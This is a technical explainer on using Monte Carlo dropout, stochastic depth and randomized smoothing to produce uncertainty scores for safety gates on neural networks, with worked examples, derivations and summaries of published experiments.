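# Monte Carlo dropout and randomized smoothing as inputs to safety gates for neural networks

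## What a safety gate needs to know about a network's output

A safety gate is a rule for deciding whether a machine may act on the output of a neural network, a program whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, are fitted to example data. A network returns an answer for every input, even when its training gave it no basis for one, so the gate needs a separate sign of when to hold the answer back. Monte Carlo dropout and randomized smoothing both provide such a sign by running the network many times with random changes and measuring how much the answers vary. Monte Carlo dropout makes these changes to the network, while randomized smoothing makes them to the input.

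### A gate on a camera network

For example, a delivery vehicle might have a forward-facing camera and a network that labels each frame "road clear" or "road blocked". If the label is "road blocked", the vehicle brakes. If it is "road clear", a gate compares a score of how doubtful the label is to a fixed threshold. The vehicle brakes if the score is above the threshold and drives on otherwise.

The gate therefore has a score, a threshold and a fallback, which here is braking. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) studies the same rule for robots that either act or defer. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) calls the gate a "supervisor", and its fallbacks include stopping a car at the side of the street and passing an image to a person. The fallback should be designed as carefully as the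 score. When Gaus and colleagues made a simulated robot drive straight on instead of waiting safely, collisions rose substantially with every score they used.

### Why the network's own confidence can mislead

The score that takes the least computation comes from a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all the results, giving values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For example, raw numbers of 4 for "clear" and 1 for "blocked" become 0.95 and 0.05. The highest value, here 0.95, is the softmax confidence.

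A network's softmax outputs obey the axioms of probability, but they are not guaranteed to match observed frequencies (*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, 2025). Labels with confidence 0.95 may therefore not be right 95% of the time. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), which introduced Monte Carlo dropout, illustrates the danger with a sketch of a two-class problem in which a point far from all training data gets class 1 with probability 1.

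*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks can be almost certain about inputs far from anything they were trained on. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so a network of them divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function inside each one. Along a straight line outwards, the input eventually stays in one region that extends to infinity. There the raw numbers for different classes change at different constant rates, and the gap between them widens without limit. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a softmax confidence of 0.73, a gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the confidence as close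 to 1 as one likes, so no threshold on softmax confidence will catch such inputs. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

An attacker can cause a confident error with an input that barely differs from an ordinary one. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network err, such as a faint pattern over an image of a blocked road that changes the label to "road clear". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes networks that misclassify such inputs with high confidence. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) reports that a network's confidence in the wrong class can even exceed its confidence in the right class on an ordinary input.

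Softmax confidence still has some value on unfamiliar inputs. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) measured how well it separates familiar images from images of another kind. It scored between 75% and 99%, depending on the datasets and network, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Methods built for the purpose typically added only 1 to 5 points. They attribute this to the way a deep network keeps the features that distinguish its training classes and filters out most others. An unfamiliar image tends to contain few of those features, or odd combinations of them, which makes the activations weaker and the confidence lower. Softmax confidence fails mainly when an unfamiliar image produces the same final-layer features as a familiar one. Pearce and colleagues did not consider deliberate attacks. Softmax confidence takes almost no extra computation,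 so a method that needs dozens of forward passes is worth using only if it performs better.

### Two reasons for doubt

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Weiss and Tonella give the example of a handwritten digit that only its writer can identify as a 1 or a 4. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could remove it. Their example is the Roman numeral for four, which is clear to a person but which a network trained only on Arabic digits has not learned to recognize.

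For the vehicle, fog that hides the road is mostly an aleatoric problem, and a first encounter with snow is mostly an epistemic one. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call this split a modelling convention, because the same variability can be aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, the uncertainty from fog is irreducible for a vehicle with only a camera, but adding radar might reduce it.

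A single softmax output can express aleatoric uncertainty by splitting its probability between classes 1 and 4. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to get from one network, so the usual approach is to compare several. Networks that fit the same training data should agree on inputs where those data determine the answer, but they can differ on other inputs. To build a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks separately from different random starting weights and use their disagreement as the uncertainty score. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this method, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as the de facto gold standard. Ensembles commonly use five networks, which requires five times the training, memory and computation of one.

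### Judging a score

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. In the example from *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), if a model gives each of a set of cases a probability of 0.3, 30% of them should come true. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) computes ECE by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

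Suppose the camera network labels 1,000 frames "road clear" and is right on 940. One bin has 600 frames with an average confidence of 0.99, and the network labels 588 of them (98%) correctly. The other has 400 frames with an average confidence of 0.95, and the network labels 352 of them (88%) correctly. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.07, or 0.034. Because the ECE is an average, it doesn't show the 0.07 gap in the second bin, which is why the 2017 paper also defines a maximum calibration error for high-risk uses.

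A gate's threshold depends above all on wrong outputs tending to get more doubtful scores than right ones. A low ECE does not guarantee this. If the network gave all of these frames a confidence of 0.94, its ECE would be zero, but the gate could not pick out the 60 errors. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports ECE alongside measures such as the Brier score, a squared-error measure of predicted probabilities, which also reward sharp predictions.

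Suppose the gate accepts 900 of the 1,000 frames, and 20 of those are wrong. The acceptance rate, the share of outputs the gate lets through, is 90%. The 20 errors, where the vehicle drives on although the road is blocked, are false accepts. The 100 rejected frames consist of the other 40 errors and 60 correct labels. Those 60 cause needless stops and are called false rejects. The error rate is 6% across all frames and 2.2% across accepted frames, but a third of all errors still get through. A reported false-accept rate should therefore include its denominator. Weiss and Tonella count wrong predictions as the "positive" class, so a false accept appears in their work as a false negative.

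These counts change with the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the score across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. If two wrong outputs have doubt scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and three right ones have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the wrong output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Pearce and colleagues used the same measure with unfamiliar images in place of wrong outputs. A score can do well at detecting one and badly at detecting the other. A score with a modest AUROC can still be useful. On a seven-class task of recognizing actions in first-person video, Gaus and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.666 for a softmax-based score, but acting on only the most confident tenth of predictions lowered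 the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%.

Some networks output a range or a set of labels instead of a single answer. Interval coverage is how often that range or set contains the true value. If a network gives 90% intervals for the distance to the next obstacle, about 900 of every 1,000 intervals should contain the true distance.

The word "coverage" is ambiguous because the literature also uses it for the share of inputs on which a system acts. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) defines it that way, as do Gaus and colleagues, and Gillis and Trappenberg's survey uses both senses. A claim of "90% coverage" might mean that 90% of intervals contain the truth, or that a robot acts on 90% of inputs and may be wrong on many of them. From here on, "interval coverage" means how often a range or set contains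 the truth, and "acceptance rate", Weiss and Tonella's term, means the share of inputs the gate lets through.

Each of these figures describes the data it was measured on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods written largely by carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, gives changed weather, a different camera setup and a street carnival as examples. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a network can be well calibrated on familiar data and still be confidently wrong after a shift.

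### Varying the network and varying the input

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any particular combination of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same input through the network repeatedly, so that each pass uses a slightly different variant of the network. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty score. Gal and Ghahramani showed that one can interpret this spread as an approximate measure of epistemic uncertainty, obtainable from any network trained with dropout. The variants resemble a deep ensemble but require training only one network. Because they all come from that network, they are highly correlated, which Gillis and Trappenberg list as a weakness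 and one reason the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data.

Randomized smoothing uses the network unchanged. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, and the original network (the base model) classifies each copy. The most common answer becomes the output of the smoothed model, and the fraction of copies that produced it is the vote share. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that when the vote share is high, no change to the input within a certain distance, called the certified radius, can alter the smoothed model's answer. In practice, the guarantee has a small, chosen probability of error because one can test only finitely many copies. It does not cover the base model's answer from a single pass, and the smoothed model's answer can be wrong even if it stays constant.

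The dropout score measures whether variants of the network agree about one input, and the vote share measures whether one network gives the same answer on nearby inputs. Four invented frames show how much the two measures can differ. The unmodified network labels all four "road clear".

| Frame | True state | "Clear" in 100 dropout passes | "Clear" in 100 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road in daylight | Clear | 100 | 100 |
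| Snowdrift across the lane | Blocked | 69 | 98 |
| Grey box on wet asphalt at dusk | Blocked | 99 | 60 |
| White roof of an overturned truck | Blocked | 100 | 100 |

A boundary separates the inputs that a network labels "clear" from those it labels "blocked". If the training data contained hardly any snow, it would do little to fix the boundary's position near the snowdrift frame, and the dropout variants would put the boundary in widely different places. Suppose the unmodified network labels the frame "clear" and its boundary lies far from the frame. Noise would then rarely push a copy of the frame across, so a gate that used only the vote share would let the vehicle drive into the drift.

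The box at dusk is the reverse case. The training data included many dark, wet roads, so nearly all dropout variants place the boundary in the same spot. The frame is just on the "clear" side of that boundary, and adding noise pushes 40 of the 100 copies across it. A gate that used only dropout would fail here because the variants agree.

In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) call a prediction consistent if its class stays the same throughout a region around the input, and confident if its uncertainty score is below a threshold. They combine the two properties to compute a distance within which the prediction either stays the same or becomes uncertain enough to reject. A gate on the invented frames could also require both properties. It would then stop for the snowdrift and the box, but it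 would produce more false rejects elsewhere.

The gate would still accept the truck. If the white roof produces the same internal features as open road, all the variants make the same mistake, and moderate noise does not correct it. Both scores then match those of the empty road in daylight, so no threshold on either can separate the two frames. Weiss and Tonella cite a real case in which a self-driving car crashed into an overturned truck, and they think this probably happened because its training data contained too few overturned trucks.

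## Computing an uncertainty score with Monte Carlo dropout

The calculation is easiest to follow from what dropout does to a single unit in training.

### Dropout during training

A unit in a network multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. Dropout first multiplies each incoming number by a random *z*, which is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit receives 2, 3 and 5, with weights 1, 1 and 0.4. Without dropout, its total is always 7, but if dropout zeroes the 3, the total falls to 4. Training software usually divides the surviving numbers by *p*, which keeps the average total over many random draws at 7. Each training example gets a new set of zeros and ones, called a mask, on each pass.

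Gal and Ghahramani use *p* for the probability of keeping a unit, but most software takes the probability of dropping it. An engineer who copies *p* = 0.9 into such software would drop 90% of the units instead of 10%. From here on, "dropout rate" means the probability of dropping a unit, 1 − *p*.

### Why the spread can stand for uncertainty

In a Bayesian neural network, the weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. The engineer starts with a prior distribution, p(ω), where ω stands for all the weights together. The training inputs X and outputs Y turn it into a posterior distribution, p(ω | X, Y), which favours weights that explain the data. The prediction for a new input x\* averages over all of them:

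p(y\* | x\*, X, Y) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

If weights that fit the training data equally well disagree about x\*, the averaged prediction spreads out, and this spread is the epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference therefore replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(ω), and adjusts q to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch and is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing a quantity that does not require the posterior:

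−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The first term is large when weights drawn from q predict the training outputs badly, and the second is large when q is far from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a family of distributions for q that turns this calculation into ordinary dropout training. For layer *i*, the random weight matrix is

Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), with each zᵢⱼ equal to 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise.

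Mᵢ is a matrix of trainable weights, and diag(zᵢ) is a diagonal matrix of the zeros and ones in zᵢ. Multiplying Mᵢ by diag(zᵢ) sets one column of Mᵢ to zero for each dropped unit. Running the network with weights drawn from q is therefore the same as making one forward pass with dropout on.

Two approximations complete the argument. For the first term, Gal and Ghahramani draw one random set of weights per training example, as dropout training already does. They replace the KL term with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. After rescaling, the objective becomes

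L = (1/N) Σₙ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖²)

Here N is the number of training examples, yₙ is the correct output for example *n*, and ŷₙ is the network's output under a random mask. E is the loss, such as squared error for regression or the softmax loss for classification. In the penalty, Wᵢ is the weights of layer *i*, bᵢ is its biases (the constants it adds), and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. The weight decay λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many engineers already minimize this objective to prevent overfitting, so they get an approximate posterior without extra training.

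The argument assumes dropout before every weight layer, and the posterior it approximates is that of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions. Its weakest step is the KL term. Under dropout, q puts all its probability on separate points, while the prior is continuous, so the divergence between them is infinite. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani give each point a tiny Gaussian width and assume a large number of hidden units. They set the width near the limit of what a computer can represent, which turns the problematic part of the divergence into a large constant that training can ignore. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) make a similar argument for a related method in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* and concede that a rigorous calculation of this divergence is "ill-posed". The derivation is a good reason to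 read the spread as epistemic uncertainty, but it does not guarantee that the spread has the right size.

### The procedure

1. Train a network with dropout and weight decay, or take one that someone has already trained this way.
2. Switch the dropout layers back to random mode and leave all other layers in their normal operating mode. Batch normalization, for example, rescales each input using the rest of its batch during training, so leaving it in training mode would let unrelated inputs affect the score.
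3. Run the same input through the network T times with a new mask each time. The T copies can share a batch if each copy gets its own mask.
4. Average the T outputs to get the prediction. For a classifier, average the softmax probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg note that averaging the raw numbers instead shifts the confidence and the calibration.
5. Compute a score from the T outputs and compare it to the gate's threshold.

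The passes are independent, so running them in parallel takes no longer than running one, as Gal and Ghahramani point out. But Weiss and Tonella note that a device with limited resources may have to run them one after another. Object detectors need a further step because each pass returns its own list of boxes. Before computing a score, Müller and colleagues group boxes from different passes by position and class, so that each group describes one object.

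### Scores for regression

For a network with one numerical output, the predictive variance is

Var(y\*) ≈ τ⁻¹ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ)²

The last two terms are the variance of the T outputs. The first term is the noise variance, which would remain even if the network had learned the underlying relationship perfectly. Its inverse, τ, is the model precision, which Gal and Ghahramani derive from the training settings as τ = p·l² / (2Nλ). The length-scale *l* expresses how quickly the engineer expects the output to vary with the input.

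Suppose five passes estimate the distance to an obstacle as 10.2, 9.8, 11.0, 10.4 and 9.6 metres. The mean is 10.2 and the variance of the outputs is 0.24. With p = 0.8, l = 1, N = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001, τ is 4 and the noise variance is 0.25. The total variance is 0.49, so the standard deviation is 0.7 metres. Without the noise term, the standard deviation would be 0.49 metres, and an interval built from it would be about 30% too narrow if the noise estimate is right. In their own benchmark, Gal and Ghahramani instead searched for the τ that best fitted validation data and derived the weight decay λ from it.

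A gate that only compares the variance to a threshold can leave out the noise term. Weiss and Tonella explain that this term is constant for a given model, so it does not change how inputs rank by uncertainty. A constant term also cannot reflect that foggy scenes are noisier than clear ones. To capture this difference, engineers can train the network to output both a mean and a variance. The average of the T variances then estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the T means estimates epistemic uncertainty. The usual training loss for such a network gives too little weight to regions the network fits badly, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe a reweighted loss that corrects this.

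The activation function also affects the score. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested their predictions far beyond the data. With dropout off, a ReLU network gave a nonsensical value with no indication of uncertainty. With Monte Carlo dropout, its mean prediction was still wrong, but the spread of its predictions grew with distance from the data. In a network with tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, the spread stayed bounded. The tanh network's score would therefore be less useful to a gate meant to catch inputs far from the training data.

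### Scores for classification

The variation ratio is the share of passes whose top class differs from the overall prediction. If 43 of 50 passes rank the predicted class first, the ratio is 7/50, or 0.14. It does not reflect how much probability each pass assigned to its top class.

Predictive entropy uses the averaged probabilities. With p̄(c) as the mean probability of class *c*,

H = −Σ p̄(c) log₂ p̄(c)

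Predictive entropy, computed from the class probabilities averaged over the dropout passes, is 0 when one class has all the probability and log₂ C bits when C classes are equally likely. It measures total uncertainty and does not separate the aleatoric part from the epistemic part.

Mutual information isolates the epistemic part by subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

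If every pass returns the same probabilities, the two terms cancel, even if those probabilities are nearly uniform. The table shows the three scores for invented examples. The first two examples come from a classifier that labels a robot's planned movement "safe" or "unsafe", and the third comes from a classifier with three classes.

| Outputs of the passes | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
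|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" at 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.97, 0.58 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| "Safe" at 0.80 in all five passes | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Half the passes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), half (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.10 |

The two robot movements have the same mean, 0.80, and the same predictive entropy, 0.72 bits. The passes for the first movement average 0.58 bits of entropy, which leaves 0.14 bits of disagreement. The passes for the second agree completely. More training data might resolve the uncertainty about the first movement but would probably not help with the second.

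A gate that used only mutual information would accept the second movement at any threshold above zero, even though the network gives it a one-in-five chance of being unsafe. Mutual information is better for choosing which inputs to label for further training, or for explaining to an operator why the gate stopped the robot. A gate that must catch both kinds of error also needs a measure of total uncertainty.

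Gillis and Trappenberg report the criticism that mutual information can underestimate disagreement when each pass spreads its probability widely. In the three-class example, half the passes choose a different class from the other half, yet the mutual information is lower than for the first robot movement, where all five passes chose "safe". One alternative is to average the KL divergence over all pairs of passes, but this can become extremely large when one pass gives a class almost no probability. The related Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded, so it is more stable. Both need a calculation for each pair, or 2,500 ordered pairs for 50 passes.

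Weiss and Tonella compared the scores in a gate. They set each threshold to reject about 10% of correct answers on uncorrupted validation images, then applied it to corrupted images. The network labelled 74% of the corrupted handwritten digits correctly. With predictive entropy, the gate accepted 45% of the corrupted digits, and 97% of the accepted labels were right. With mutual information, it accepted 55%, and 91% were right. On corrupted photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, accuracy among accepted images was 75% with predictive entropy and 67% with mutual information. The scores performed almost the same on uncorrupted images, so an engineer who tests only on those could easily miss the difference.

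### Choosing the dropout rate and the layers

Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the dropout rate controls both how strongly dropout regularizes the network in training and how large the uncertainty comes out. A rate chosen for accuracy may therefore be a poor choice for the gate. The rate's effect on uncertainty may be smaller after long training. In the carbon dioxide experiment, Gal and Ghahramani found that tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 began with different amounts of uncertainty but were almost indistinguishable once training had converged. Elsewhere in the paper, they used rates from 0.005 for very small networks to 0.5 for a digit classifier.

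The dropout rate can also be learned during training. Gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps, cannot adjust the rate through a mask that jumps between 0 and 1, so some methods use a smooth substitute for the mask. The objective must also reward uncertainty, because minimizing training error alone would tend to push the rate towards zero. Gillis and Trappenberg list learned dropout among the attempts to correct Monte Carlo dropout's narrow range of weight distributions.

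Some engineers add dropout to a network that has already been trained. In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) inserted it after every convolution layer of a network that labels each pixel of a road scene. The network's error was 0.21 both without dropout and at a drop rate of 0.4, but rose to 0.22 at 0.6 and 0.34 at 0.9. Object detectors tolerated less dropout. With little retraining, Müller and colleagues had to keep drop rates near 0.01, so they trained the detectors for another 12 to 20 rounds with dropout active. Retraining also has a theoretical advantage, because the variational argument applies only to weights fitted under dropout.

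The argument also requires dropout before every weight layer, but many image networks have it only near the end. In their digit experiment, Gal and Ghahramani applied dropout only before the last fully connected layer. As they gradually rotated an image of a 1, the network classified it as a 1, then a 5, then a 7. For the images classified as 5, the softmax outputs from 100 passes covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so dropout before that one layer was enough to reveal the network's uncertainty.

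Last-layer dropout takes much less computation than dropout throughout the network because the earlier layers run only once. If the last layer accounts for 1% of the work of a full pass, 50 repetitions take about as much computation as 1.5 ordinary passes. However, all the repetitions share one set of features. If the earlier layers represent an overturned truck as open road, every repetition uses that same wrong representation. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a study in which last-layer dropout clearly improved on a single softmax output but achieved only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network.

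The best position for the random layers depends on the model. Müller and colleagues tried several positions in three object detectors. Early layers gave the best calibration and the best ranking of predictions by uncertainty in Faster R-CNN, while late layers were best on both measures in RT-DETRx. In YOLOv8x, early layers were better for calibration and late layers were better for ranking. A gate depends mainly on ranking, so its designers should compare positions by ranking quality on their own validation data.

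### How many passes to run

The score is estimated from a random sample, so running the same input again gives a slightly different value. If the outputs roughly follow a normal distribution, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from T passes is about 1/√(2(T − 1)), or 35% for 5 passes, 24% for 10, 10% for 50 and 7% for 100. Halving the error takes about four times as many passes. The formula is only a guide, because Gal and Ghahramani expect the outputs to cluster around several values instead of one.

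The variation ratio is coarser, since with 10 passes it can only be a multiple of 0.1. If 5% of all possible masks would change the label to "unsafe", 10 passes have a 60% chance of missing all of them, and 50 passes have an 8% chance. Estimates of mutual information tend to be too low, by roughly one part in T when the passes differ only a little. The variance formula above also gives values that are too low by one part in T on average. Dividing by T − 1 instead of T corrects this.

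These errors matter most for inputs near the threshold, where the gate might accept a frame on one run and reject it on the next. Using the same T in operation as when setting the threshold keeps the bias the same. Reusing a fixed set of masks makes decisions repeatable but does not make the estimate more accurate. Extra passes bring the score closer to the spread of q, but that may be far from the spread of the true posterior.

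The number of passes varies widely. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth graphs but considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. Müller and colleagues tried 5 to 20 on object detectors and found that the number had only a minor effect on accuracy and ranking across a whole dataset. Dataset-wide results can hide unstable decisions on single inputs, so a designer should also run the gate several times on each borderline input and count how often its decision changes.

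### Sharing passes across video frames

Neighbouring frames from a camera running at 30 frames per second are nearly identical, so Vogt and colleagues make one dropout pass per frame and compute the score from the last few frames together. Their rolling method needs three passes to cover three frames, instead of the nine needed with three passes per frame. Dropout at moderate rates barely changed the network's error, so they propose also using the same pass for the road labels, which removes the separate pass without dropout.

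Their score counts how many passes assign each class to a pixel. With nᵢ as the number of passes that choose class *i*, and n_max as the largest of these counts,

u = 1 − exp(n_max/T) / Σᵢ exp(nᵢ/T)

The sum includes only classes that at least one pass chose. If all five passes agree, u is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.35 and a split of three to two gives 0.45, so the first disagreement has by far the largest effect. The score for the frame is the average of u over all pixels.

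The rolling method also counts the vehicle's movement as disagreement, because an object's edge shifts from one pixel to the next between frames. At 30 frames per second, the average score was 0.033 over three frames and 0.065 over nine. For ordinary dropout on a single frame, Vogt and colleagues report 0.035 with nine passes and give two different figures for three passes, 0.022 and 0.032. Lower frame rates raised the rolling method's nine-frame score to as much as 0.118, so a threshold set at one frame rate and driving speed may be wrong at another. The window also slows the gate's reaction, because when an unfamiliar object first appears, only the newest of the nine frames contains it.

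### Stochastic depth for networks without suitable dropout layers

Ordinary dropout works less well in convolutional layers because neighbouring values carry much the same information, so the network can easily recover a dropped value from its neighbours. DropBlock removes whole patches instead, but in tests by Müller and colleagues it severely degraded two modern detectors unless they applied it only to the last layer of the main network.

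Their alternative uses the residual blocks found in most modern image networks. A residual block adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum. Stochastic depth randomly leaves out the correction:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + bₗ · Fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the input to block *l*, Fₗ is the correction it computes, and bₗ is 1 with the block's survival probability and 0 otherwise. When bₗ is 0, the input passes through unchanged, so the network is one block shorter for that pass. Engineers normally skip blocks at random only during training. Monte Carlo stochastic depth also does so in operation, divides each surviving correction by the survival probability, and computes the same scores from T passes. It works only in networks whose blocks can pass their input through unchanged. At low drop rates, many passes are identical. With 15 blocks and a drop rate of 0.05, 46% of passes skip no blocks, so a small T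 may include few distinct variants of the network.

Müller and colleagues compared stochastic depth and dropout on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. They measured how well the uncertainty scores ranked predictions by rejecting the most uncertain first and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. For RT-DETRx, where both methods used the same layers, drop rate, number of passes and confidence cut-off, stochastic depth raised this average from 0.726 to 0.784. Detection accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.484 to 0.463. The other two detectors showed the same trade-off, but their best settings differed between the methods, so part of the difference may come from the settings. A gate can benefit from the better ranking only if the detections are still accurate enough for the vehicle or robot.

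### Checking accuracy with dropout on

Before judging the score, engineers should check that the network still works with dropout on. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) trained 19 transformer language models to judge statements true or false, then ran each test item 100 times at a dropout rate of 0.1. Ten of the 19 were less accurate with dropout on. The largest drop was in a version of RoBERTa already fine-tuned for question answering, whose accuracy fell from 0.735 to 0.497. ALBERT, a smaller model, fell from 0.640 to 0.489. Half the statements were true, so guessing would score 0.5.

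Ten models doing worse with dropout is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would leave about half the models slightly worse even if dropout made no difference. With only 200 test items, an accuracy near 0.735 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the fifth-largest drop, 0.044, could be partly noise. The two largest drops are far too big to be explained by noise. Caiado and Hahsler suspect that random masking breaks the finely tuned internal features that specialized models develop, but they did not test this.

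They also conclude that dropout harms factual recall much more than reasoning. With a dropout rate of 0.6 throughout the network, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.533 on the recall items but stayed near 0.49 on the reasoning items. However, the models were already guessing on the reasoning items, so dropout could not have lowered their accuracy much. The largest model had about 355 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have, so the results may not apply to them.

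The reported accuracies are averages over single passes. A gate would normally use the averaged prediction, which can be more accurate when different passes make different mistakes. A useful check is to compare three results on the same validation data: accuracy with dropout off, the average accuracy of single passes with dropout on, and the accuracy of the averaged prediction. If accuracy is good only with dropout off, the system can take its answer from a pass without dropout and use the random passes only for the score. The score would then measure disagreement among versions of the network with some units removed, which may be a poor guide to the uncertainty of the answer the system uses.

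Engineers should also confirm that the software switches dropout on and off as intended. In Caiado and Hahsler's results, the accuracy of one model, GPT-Neo, did not vary across 100 passes with dropout supposedly on. Its answers may have been very stable, or dropout may never have been active. ALBERT's accuracy varied slightly even with dropout set to zero, which suggests that some random component was still running. Running the same input twice in each setting can reveal both faults, because the raw outputs should differ when dropout is on and match when it is off.

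## Checking whether the dropout score can be trusted

Monte Carlo dropout returns a spread for every input, whether or not the spread reflects what the network has learned. A good epistemic score should shrink as training data accumulate and grow where data are missing. There are mathematical reasons to doubt that the dropout score does either, and in several experiments it failed to grow where data were missing.

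### More data may not reduce the spread

At a fixed dropout rate, training on a thousand copies of a dataset produces the same spread as training on the dataset once, as Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The training objective averages the loss over the examples, so copying every example leaves it unchanged. A Bayesian posterior would narrow, because it would count each copied example as a new observation. The paper calls this result "somewhat contrived", but fresh observations can fail to reduce the spread in the same way.

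Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and must estimate the mean of noisy measurements whose true mean is 2. Dropout keeps the weight with probability 0.9 and divides it by 0.9 when it survives. The output is w/0.9 in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest. With enough measurements, and leaving out weight decay, training minimizes

0.9 (2 − w/0.9)² + 0.1 (2 − 0)²

plus a constant for the noise. Only the first term depends on *w*, and it is zero at w = 1.8. The fitted model therefore outputs 2 in 90% of passes and 0 in 10%, which gives a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6.

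Further measurements change neither figure. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the prior is weak, the true posterior's standard deviation after n measurements is 1/√n, which is 0.1 after 100 measurements and 0.01 after 10,000. At 10,000 measurements, the dropout spread is 60 times too large. Weight decay does not correct this, because its coefficient λ is proportional to 1/n in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, so the penalty fades as data accumulate and the spread grows slightly.

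The spread depends on the size of the network. If 100 units with independent masks share a task, losing a few of them barely changes the total, and the standard deviation is about 0.07. That is a fifth of the true posterior's standard deviation after 10 measurements and seven times it after 10,000.

The usual reply is to tune the dropout rate or learn it from the data. According to *Concrete Dropout* (2017), well-calibrated uncertainty requires a search over dropout rates, which takes too much computation for large models. It proposes learning the rate during training with a smooth dropout mask. The rate can then fall as data accumulate, which reduces the spread.

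In the one-weight model, a dropout rate of 0.0025% would give the correct standard deviation of 0.01 after 10,000 measurements. But all of that spread would come from the one pass in 40,000 that returns 0, so a gate that made 50 passes would almost always measure no spread. Larger networks suffer less from this because many units contribute to the spread. Learning the rate can correct the overall amount of uncertainty, but it does little to correct how uncertainty varies between inputs, because each layer uses the same rate for every input. Osband and colleagues note that learning the rate also gives no guarantee about how far the result is from exact Bayesian inference.

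### Whether the method is Bayesian

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout is essentially not Bayesian. They tested it on a model simple enough to have an exact posterior, a sum of ten fixed functions with unknown weights, fitted to noisy observations. Dropout keeps or removes each weight, so it can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions, and none of them generated the data. Dropout therefore gives the true function zero probability, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution is infinite. For several Gaussian approximations, the same divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2.

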